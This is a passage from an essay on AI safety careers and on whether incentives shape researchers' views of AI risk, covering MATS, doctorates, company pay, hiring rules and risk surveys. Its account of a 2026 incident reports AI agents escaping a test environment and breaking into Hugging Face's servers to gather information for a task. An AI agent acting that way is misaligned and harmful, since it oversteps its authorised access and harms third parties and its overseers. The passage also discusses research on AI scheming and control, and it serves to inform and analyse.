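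Competition for jobs could soon increase. In 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year, which at 120 places each would mean 360 fellows. Full-time jobs in the field grew from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or about 40% a year. At that rate, the field would add about 440 jobs in the following year, and MATS fellows alone could fill most of them. Donors' budgets have grown faster than the number of jobs, so there may be more openings. If there aren't, newcomers have already lost some of the advantage of entering an uncrowded field.

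### The doctorate and the first papers

A computing graduate loses little by choosing AI safety when applying for a doctorate, because the admissions penalty applies to people who change discipline. The choice matters more once the student has to publish.

In 2023 a doctoral student in Amsterdam predicted that universities would do a growing share of safety research, because they have most of the researchers and most of the ordinary research money. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* gave modest evidence: one member of the Amsterdam faculty wanted to design a course and four others had begun to read about the subject. The prediction has held up well, at least for conference papers, most of which now come from authors with no link to a known safety organisation.

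The student thought this growth could make a doctorate either more or less worthwhile. Someone who wants an academic career gains from more colleagues, reviewers and posts, but someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe may prefer work that academics neglect, and has less reason to join as the field fills up. So a field that becomes respectable can attract career-minded students while losing some of its original recruits.

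A commenter on the post doubted that a student could earn a doctorate by working on the most extreme worries. The commenter argued that serious AI venues accept only papers that show something works or offer a theory to explain a known phenomenon. Work on controlling a fully autonomous system that does not exist yet does neither, and the commenter could not imagine publishing enough of it for a dissertation. Conferences have since accepted hundreds of safety papers a year, but very few on scheming or control, so a student who studies those subjects still takes a larger risk than one who studies interpretability.

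Researchers who do publish early papers can be cited often. MATS reports about 215 publications in four years, with more than 17,000 citations, or about 79 each. The programme's h-index is 59, which means that 59 of the papers, more than a quarter, have at least 59 citations each, so the high average does not come only from a few famous papers. But MATS picks its fellows from a large pool and gives them well-known mentors, so an ordinary doctoral student should not expect the same results from choosing the same subject.

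### A university or a company

A safety researcher, with or without a doctorate, can usually earn far more at a company than at a university. Transformer reports that the average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. If the stipend is $40,000, the salary is $200,000, and a five-year doctorate costs $800,000 in lost pay, not counting any shares in the company. This estimate is too high for people whom OpenAI would not hire without a doctorate. The salary gap is smaller for professors, since an American assistant professor of computer science commonly earns $100,000 to $150,000 for a nine-month year, but universities offer nothing comparable to the shares.

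Postdoctoral posts, the usual step between a doctorate and a professorship, are hard to get in every subject. A record 21,627 people applied for the European Union's main postdoctoral fellowships in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Record-breaking demand for EU research fellowships as competition soars* (2026). If a fellowship costs €240,000, the budget of about €399 million pays for about 1,660 people, or 8% of the applicants. Unlike a historian, a safety researcher with a company offer can avoid this competition.

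Companies also have the frontier models. Training one in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, and the developers keep the most capable systems closed to outsiders. Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study state-of-the-art models, and that work done without access to them can seem less relevant. That feeling is partly mistaken, since some company employees report having little more access than academics do.

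These attractions have drawn AI researchers in general into industry. In their 2023 study of industry's influence, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that the share of new AI PhDs going into industry rose from about 21% in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020. Companies' hiring of AI professors has risen eightfold since 2006, much faster than the number of computer science faculty. These figures are several years old and do not separate safety researchers from the rest, but the pull on safety researchers is probably at least as strong, because companies need people who can make models do what customers want.

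### Why departures may weaken academic groups

Academic incentives can favour safety research and still produce few safety professors, because the papers that would earn a faculty post also attract company recruiters. Tomek Korbak, for example, wrote his doctorate on aligning language models in the GPT-2 era, long before the subject was popular, then went to Anthropic and later OpenAI.

An academic field can lose most of its graduates without shrinking. If a professor trains 20 doctoral students in a career, only one of them has to become a professor to keep the number of professors steady. But a young field needs to grow, and it grows more slowly if the people who would have started new groups leave. Losing a professor does more damage, because students may have to find another supervisor halfway through a dissertation, and the department may lose the only person who could judge future applicants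 in AI safety.

Researchers who leave universities can still provide some of this training. MATS, for example, has used more than 100 mentors, many from companies. But a 12-week MATS project, even with a year's extension, is shorter than a doctorate, and company mentors may prefer questions that matter to their employers.

The departures would most harm subjects that companies neglect. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They also asked whether each kind of research would improve a company's reputation, satisfy regulators or make its products more useful.

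| Subject | Company papers |
|---|---|
| Better training from human feedback | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge from models | 2 |
| Models deliberately trained to misbehave, for testing remedies | 1 |
| Risks from AI systems interacting with one another | 0 |
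| Control of models that may have harmful aims | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little more reason to study safe design, deliberately misbehaving models or interactions between systems. Those subjects might progress slowly without academics, governments or donors. The count leaves out unpublished work, which may be considerable because companies can have commercial or security reasons to withhold results. It also ends in mid-2024, before many of the incidents that have since made misbehaving agents a practical problem for companies. The neglected subjects are attractive to academics because a company with a thousand times the computing power is less likely to publish the same result first.

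### What a company job can cost

The clearest academic drawback of a company job is that some of the work may never be published. According to Transformer, around 2022 companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what staff could publish, as they turned research into products. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, was "relatively well-insulated" from commercial pressure but suspected that avoiding it would be harder now.

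Restrictions on publishing make it hard to return to academia after working at a company. Hiring committees can't give credit for confidential work, so someone who spends five years on it may return to the academic job market with no more publications than a new graduate. A professor who takes leave to work at a company runs less risk, as long as the university keeps the post open.

Safety researchers can also lose their jobs. In October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak and two colleagues, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. In July the company had revealed that several of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers to get information for a task. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

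OpenAI said it fired the three researchers for a "breach of trust". In the Associated Press story in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. OpenAI told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no details and did not connect the firings with METR.

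The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, though he considered that communication his job. Wang says the company accused her of reading an executive's email. The open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says she had received access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he removed sensitive details from what he shared and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

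Outsiders cannot settle this while OpenAI withholds the details. Any company might dismiss staff who mishandled confidential material, and the researchers have an obvious interest in defending their own version. Their complaint about unclear rules is easier to assess, because they say OpenAI was still working out its policies during the investigation, and they ask it to state how employees may deal with outside safety groups. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats have since asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers.

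The dispute gives someone choosing between employers a reason to value tenure, which makes it very hard for a university to dismiss a professor so abruptly. Doctoral students and postdocs don't have that protection, and they often depend on one supervisor for money and references. But a student who falls out with a supervisor can usually still publish their results.

### Faculty posts and tenure

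Universities are hiring for AI while many cut back elsewhere. *Fall Jobs Post 2026*, on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, describes falling enrolment in computer science and hiring freezes at many universities. Yet quite a few departments are advertising several posts, perhaps because they are starting AI degrees. Most of the hiring is at universities with large endowments and at leading state universities, so a strong candidate may get a job more easily at a top department than at a middling one.

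The post advises candidates to discuss AI in both their research and teaching statements, because departments need people to teach the new degrees. This demand favors safety researchers who can teach machine learning. But the post is one observer's impression of the job market for theorists, and it does not separate safety jobs from other AI jobs. A department that advertises for "AI" could hire a safety researcher or someone who makes models faster. Saphra had a professorship waiting at Boston University when she spoke to Transformer, which at least shows that interpretability researchers can get faculty jobs.

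In the United States, tenure comes about six years after hiring, once the department has asked senior professors elsewhere to assess the candidate's work. AI safety has fewer senior professors to ask, and those from neighbouring fields may judge the work by other standards. Most people hired since ChatGPT's release have not reached this stage, so it is too early to tell from their cases how tenure committees treat the subject.

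### When committees stop counting papers

AI has made papers much easier to produce, which lowers the value of a long publication list. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 in response. According to Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), each author may appear on at most five submissions, and reviewers will see authors' names. One author must explain the work in a video of 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use.

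Hiring may change as well. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) endorses a statement in which a group of theory faculty recommend that committees consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, along with any number of earlier ones. They also recommend testing more thoroughly whether candidates understand that work, for instance by having them explain it at a blackboard. Fortnow asks why it took AI to make departments put quality first, and repeats a joke about deans counting papers because they can't read them.

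Some European institutions, including German and Dutch funders, already judge applicants on a few selected publications. In *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta*, Huiberts writes that every hiring committee she has sat on asked candidates for three papers, though only one or two of the jobs she applied for did. She argues that where this is the rule, junior researchers should care only about their best three papers.

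Judging researchers by a few of their papers, instead of by how many they publish, should help people who take risks on a new subject. Suppose two researchers each start ten projects, with results that match Foster and colleagues' figures for biomedical chemistry. The cautious one studies known links and publishes nine papers, which get 8.38 citations each on average. The other studies chemicals nobody has looked at and publishes only six, which get 12.90 each. Their citations total about 75 and 77. A committee that counts papers prefers the first researcher, but one that reads three papers from each will probably prefer the second.

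The advantage is smaller for someone with little time. If a doctoral student can attempt only five projects, the chance of publishing at least three papers is 99% if nine in ten projects succeed, and 68% if six in ten do. A student who takes up an unproven safety problem could therefore reach the job market with fewer than three papers. The rule works better for people returning from companies, who may have published only a few papers but good ones.

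For the next few years, the July 2026 cut-off will favour researchers who started earlier. Someone who published 30 papers before that date can submit all of them plus three more, while a student who started in autumn 2026 can submit only three. The cut-off is a reasonable defence against AI-written papers, but it preserves the value of existing agendas just as new people are entering AI safety. The advantage will fade as committees give less weight to old work.

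Anyone can count papers, but judging three of them closely takes someone who knows the subject, and a department new to safety may not have such a person. When Fortnow chaired a department, he asked candidates to submit one paper, but he isn't sure that anybody always read it. Committees could rely on recommendation letters instead, but letter writers in computer science exaggerate, and many letters now seem to be AI-generated. Fortnow suggests that AI could read applications more thoroughly than professors do, especially applications from less familiar universities. That might help candidates from outside the usual departments, though he suspects that computer scientists would be uneasy about it.

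He also worries that departments will end up rewarding access to more expensive AI models. A three-paper limit doesn't address this, since a candidate with a large computing budget can try many more ideas before choosing the best three. Safety researchers at companies would have the largest budgets, but this would help them only if their employers let them publish the results.

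## Whether incentives shape what researchers believe about risk

Money, credit and jobs clearly influence what researchers work on. The devaluation argument goes further, because a professor could avoid safety research for career reasons and still believe that advanced AI is dangerous. Incentives could affect what researchers say or think about the danger in three ways:

1. They privately think the risk is serious but hide it from colleagues and funders.
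2. They avoid looking into the question, so they never form a considered view.
3. They do look into it, but their interests bend their judgement.

If researchers hide concern about risk, anonymous surveys should reveal it. If they have avoided the subject, they should know little about the arguments, and some should change their minds when they hear them. If their interests bias their judgement, researchers who know the arguments equally well should still disagree, and those with the most to lose should worry least.

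The third claim is the hardest to test, because people choose jobs that suit their beliefs. Someone who thinks AI is safe is more likely to join an AI company, so employees there could be less worried than academics even if their salaries changed nobody's mind. A good test would follow the same people as their incentives changed, which none of the main surveys did.

### What four surveys found

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in autumn 2019. They defined safety research broadly, as making AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at following the operator's intentions, so a researcher could support it without worrying about extinction. In a similar survey in 2016, a smaller share, 47%, wanted more priority for safety, but that survey's definition mentioned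 long-term existential risks, so some of the increase may come from the change in wording.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of an October 2023 AI Impacts survey that included direct questions about extinction. The survey team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues the year before, and offered $50 for taking part. Each respondent gave a probability for one of three versions of the question. The median was 5% for AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and also 5% for this happening within 100 years. It was 10% for the version limited to disasters caused by people's inability to control AI. That event is narrower than the first, so it can't be more likely, and the higher figure suggests that many answers were rough guesses.

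In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) set out to explain why experts' risk estimates differ. Field measured how well people knew certain AI safety concepts and how far they agreed with nine statements about risk. In the University College London survey that Responsible AI UK describes, researchers could name their greatest worry in their own words.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | Question | Main result |
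|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 524 conference authors | 17% | How much priority should AI safety, broadly defined, have? | 68% wanted more than at present |
| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors from six venues | 15% | How likely is AI to cause extinction or something similar? | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Field | 111 people, two thirds of them academics | About 10% | Do you agree with these statements about AI risk? | 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
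| University College London | More than 4,000 researchers | 4% | What worries you most about AI? | 3.4% of 3,718 coded answers named existential risk |

### Why the results differ

The 5% and the 3.4% are compatible because they come from different questions, one about how likely extinction is and the other about which risk worries researchers most. If 100 researchers each thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction, all 100 could still name misinformation as their greatest worry. The surveys also agree about misinformation. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario listed.

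The 3.4% also depends on how the London team sorted the answers. The team put alignment and control (4.0%) and the loss of human agency (1.0%) under separate headings. Together, the three headings cover at most 8.4% of researchers, since one answer could count under several. That is still a small minority, and more researchers named hype (5.1%) than existential risk.

In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. A person can consistently hold both views, but citing only the first figure makes the profession sound more worried than it is.

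Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers, but their 5% estimate is probably better evidence that they don't dismiss the risk than of how large they think it is.

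### Who did not answer

Most of the people each team contacted never replied, which matters a lot if people who are worried about AI are more likely to take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example. People attending a Harvard event on AI existential risk answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, and their median answer before the event was around 50%. They were a different population from the survey's respondents and answered two years later, but much of the gap between the two groups probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event.

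Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the AI Impacts questions but declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many took the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and that some required him to assume someone would eventually build a machine better than people at everything. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts gets money from funders linked to effective altruism, who had also supported campaigns about existential risk.

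Katja Grace answers these objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of people who answered any question reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so AI safety enthusiasts can't have produced that figure. Grace adds that the money was easy to raise and that much of it was spent on paying respondents to reduce this kind of bias.

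These replies address the concern that the survey drew too many worried people better than the concern that it drew too few sceptics. In the survey, 57.8% of respondents put the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, at 5% or more. Nobody knows how the non-respondents would have answered. Grace's rough guess, from a tiny informal poll, is that about 10% of them stayed away because of their opinions. If all of that 10% had answered zero and the other non-respondents had answered like the respondents, the share would fall to about 53%, and the median would still be at least 5%. But if non-respondents in general were only half as likely as respondents to answer 5% or more, the share would be about 33% and the median would be below 5%.

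### Whether people with more to lose worry less

The easiest comparison is between researchers in industry and academia, and it gives the devaluation argument little support. People in industry often own shares in AI companies and work on the models that safety laws would restrict, so by that argument they should be less worried than academics. Yet the AI Impacts survey found a median estimate of 5% in both groups, and Responsible AI UK reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk. Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference in how highly the two groups wanted safety research to be prioritized.

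In Field's survey, people in industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale against 3.27. The survey included only 18 people from industry, so this gap could easily be due to chance. The ten safety researchers averaged 1.57, a much clearer difference.

A defender of the devaluation argument could reply that both groups have built their careers on AI, so their interests bias their judgement equally. A comparison by subfield would test this, because safety research threatens some agendas and helps others. If the argument is right, researchers who make large models more capable should worry least, and those who make systems robust should worry more. None of the four surveys reports estimates of extinction risk by subfield.

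The evidence on seniority is nearly as thin. In the AI Impacts survey, neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on when people expected machines to outperform humans at every task. Researchers with careers to protect could dismiss the danger by saying it is far off, but senior researchers did not give significantly later dates than others. These forecasts only cover timing, though, and someone can expect powerful AI soon and still think it will be safe.

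Eminent researchers may also be missing from the data. Margaret Mitchell, who ignored her survey invitation, told Scientific American that such surveys attract junior people with less email to answer. The 2019 survey fits her guess. Respondents had an average h-index of 14.4, compared with 19.7 for a sample of non-respondents, and 33% were doctoral students, compared with 20%. Surveys therefore provide the least evidence about the professors with the most valuable agendas.

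The surveys are somewhat more useful for judging whether researchers hide their concern. A median of 5% is higher than the public dismissals of the 2010s would suggest, but those dismissals came from a few famous people, while most survey respondents were other researchers, many of whom may never have had to give a number before. Respondents also don't seem to be suppressing alarm, since 55% said that concerns about future risks come from misunderstanding AI research to a large extent or almost entirely.

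One pattern in the AI Impacts survey does fit researchers' career interests. Although 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems, they generally did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Researchers might say this to justify staying with their own agendas, or because they agree with Hanson that it is too early to make progress on alignment.

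### Whether researchers avoid the question

If avoidance explains the lack of concern, people who know less about the arguments should be less worried. Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Respondents who knew the concept better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated or that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI.

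Field concludes that unfamiliarity may explain more of the scepticism than disagreement does, but the correlations are weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view (0.23² ≈ 0.05). Worry could also lead to familiarity, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Grace and colleagues make the same point about their own survey, in which people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median estimate of 9% and those who had thought little gave 5%.

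Field also had each respondent read a randomly assigned text, either a short passage by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy or the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a news article that did not mention extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. A few minutes' reading is a weak test of an argument that takes a book to set out, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey.

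Longer conversations may have more effect. In early 2022 Vael Gates, then a researcher at Stanford, interviewed about 100 AI researchers and took them through the standard arguments for existential risk. They disagreed about whether the arguments were sound. Some expected ordinary AI development to solve the alignment problem, and others thought that nobody would give a powerful system a dangerous goal. In a follow-up months later, about half of those who replied said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs. Some may have said this to be polite to their interviewer, but the result suggests that many had not settled the question beforehand.

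Gates also found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to philosophical writing. Researchers could therefore have ignored the early case for existential risk because of how it was written and who wrote it, without knowing or caring what it implied for their careers.

Nathan and Hyams (2022), in *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, found more direct signs of avoidance. They interviewed 15 people working on AI or biotechnology, more than a third of them at the top of their field. A senior AI researcher did not want to have to think about policy at all, because it was "boring and distressing". Of those two words, only "distressing" suggests avoiding an unwelcome conclusion. Nathan and Hyams attributed most of the lack of interest to what they call an "engineering mindset", in which curiosity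 about how things work crowds out questions about governing them.

Many of the people Nathan and Hyams interviewed had detailed opinions on policy but described their colleagues as uninterested. Nathan and Hyams offer two explanations. Scientists may care more than they admit to one another, which would support the claim that they hide their concern. Or the people who agreed to an interview may have been more interested in policy than their colleagues. The interviewees saw economic incentives as the main influence on research culture, but they mostly complained about industry, where technical work pays so well that it draws talented people away from policy, and were more positive about academic incentives.

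### When researchers understated what models could do

Bias is easier to detect in claims that somebody can check. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022), Samuel Bowman argued that researchers in natural language processing often made language models sound weaker than they were. One of his examples was a 2017 experiment in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a misleading sentence to passages in a reading test. The average score of 16 systems fell from 75% to 36%. Later papers still cited the result as a weakness of language models in general, although newer models were much harder to fool.

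Random mistakes would have exaggerated the models' abilities about as often as they understated them. Bowman did not deny that hype was also common, but he thought that researchers' well-meant efforts to resist it had produced false claims about the technology's limits. He warned that such claims would make researchers less credible when they criticised real harms, and would leave people less prepared for much more capable systems.

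Researchers also had a professional reason to understate what models could do, because a known weakness gives the next paper a problem to solve. Someone whose agenda depends on the failures of language models has little reason to check whether the latest model still fails. We can't tell from Bowman's examples whether researchers acted on this motive or sincerely disliked hype, and social pressure later turned against reporting weaknesses, as Choi found when people attacked her multiplication results. Still, Bowman's examples are better evidence of biased judgement than any of the surveys, because the models' scores show that the claims were wrong.

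### Bengio and Hinton

Bengio is the best-known example of avoidance. He had followed Russell's argument but carried on with his research, and he later described psychological barriers to accepting the risk, including the wish to feel good about one's work. He changed his mind only after ChatGPT's release made human-level AI seem much closer.

Hinton's account has less to do with avoidance. He left Google in spring 2023, at 75, and told *The New York Times* that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind because language models could already do things he had expected to take much longer, such as explain why a joke was funny. He had also come to suspect that digital systems learn better than brains do, because thousands of copies of a model can share what each learns. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers without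 considering the effect on Google. That supports the claim that jobs restrict what researchers say, though by his own account he had not been hiding this concern for long.

Hinton's and Bengio's accounts prove little about the profession. They are famous because both men changed their minds, and researchers who looked into the risk and remained unconvinced have no such change to describe. Memory is also unreliable, and someone who now believes in the danger may interpret an earlier, reasonable doubt as self-deception. The evidence changed too, so neither account shows what either man would have believed in 2015 with a different career. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for the same work, saw the same models and was not persuaded. His job at Meta may not explain the difference, since Hinton had worked for Google.

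Their interests have also changed. Bengio now leads LawZero, which depends on donors and grant panels taking the risk seriously. If his earlier career is a reason to distrust what he believed in 2015, the same reasoning applies to his current role and beliefs.

### The same test for safety researchers

Safety researchers gain money and standing if the risk is real, or if funders think it is. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. Those projects began with great excitement. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", her trainers thought she might have invented a name for it, but she may have been signing about the water and then the bird.

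Summerfield and colleagues found that both fields attribute human traits too readily, rely on striking anecdotes, and lack a clear theory to test. A model that writes about deceiving its developers might be pursuing a hidden aim or continuing a story that the prompt suggested. Summerfield and colleagues recommended proper control conditions and more cautious language. They also noted that many of the AI researchers already believed that dangerous AI was near. People with that belief may be less likely to look for a mundane explanation, just as the apes' trainers were.

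The critique came from people inside a government body that funds safety research, which is some evidence that the field can tolerate criticism. It also came before the worst incidents with AI agents. In 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, which seriously weakened the idea that such behaviour appears only in artificial tests. However, the agents were looking for information to complete a task, which is dangerous but not scheming.

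Defenders of safety researchers reply that anyone who wanted money would work on capabilities instead. Companies pay far more for improving models than universities or non-profits pay people with the same skills to study the risks, and in the 2010s safety work brought more ridicule than status. This is a good argument about why people entered the field, but it is weaker for those who have spent years in it. They would face a pivot penalty if they left, and would lose standing among colleagues if they announced that the danger was small. Professors in other fields, such as computer vision, face the same kind of pressure.

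The large gap between safety researchers and other respondents in Field's survey doesn't show that working in safety biased the researchers' judgement. People who think AI is harmless seldom choose to work on making it safe, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single AI safety fellowship, which also paid for the survey.

Another approach is to ask people with no career in AI. In a forecasting tournament in 2022, specialists in AI risk gave a median chance of 3% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38%. One explanation is that the specialists were too worried, either because of their interests or because worried people are more likely to enter the field. But having no stake in the field did not make the superforecasters more accurate about AI progress, which both groups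 underestimated. The superforecasters put the chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and the specialists put it at 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

Grants could provide a better test. Someone could have surveyed everyone who submitted a full proposal to the Alignment Project, asking about extinction risk before the funding decision and again two years later. If the winners had grown more concerned relative to applicants who narrowly missed out, that would suggest that working on safety increases concern. It still wouldn't show whether the cause was being paid to study the subject or learning more about it.

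### A motive does not make a belief false

A person's motive for believing something affects only how much weight to give their word, and does not show that the belief is wrong. Tobacco companies had a motive to say that smoking was safe, and cancer charities had a motive to say that it was dangerous, but scientists settled the question by studying smokers.

Let *a* be the chance that a researcher warns of danger if AI is dangerous, and *b* the chance that they warn of danger if it is not. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears the warning should multiply their odds of danger by *a*/*b*. A listener who starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should therefore end at odds of *a* to 9*b*.

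| Researcher who gives the warning | *a* | *b* | Listener's estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would warn of danger whatever the truth | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| Leans towards warning but responds to evidence | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Has a strong interest in denying danger | 30% | 3% | 53% |

The first researcher's warning is evidence of neither danger nor safety, so the listener's estimate of the risk stays at 10%. People overlook this when they claim that safety researchers are only after grants and conclude that AI is safe, or when they treat a sceptic's shares in an AI company as evidence of danger.

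The last row explains why Bengio's and Hinton's warnings impressed so many people. But it assumes that the listener picked the researcher before knowing what they would say. Among thousands of AI researchers, a few would warn of danger even if there were none, and newspapers would report those few. When a listener hears only from people who changed their minds, their warnings deserve much less weight.

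Evidence about apes ended the ape-language dispute. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had hoped to show that a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky could form sentences, and at first he believed Nim had done so. Then he studied the videotapes and saw that Nim was often copying signs his teachers had just made. Terrace published that conclusion in 1979.
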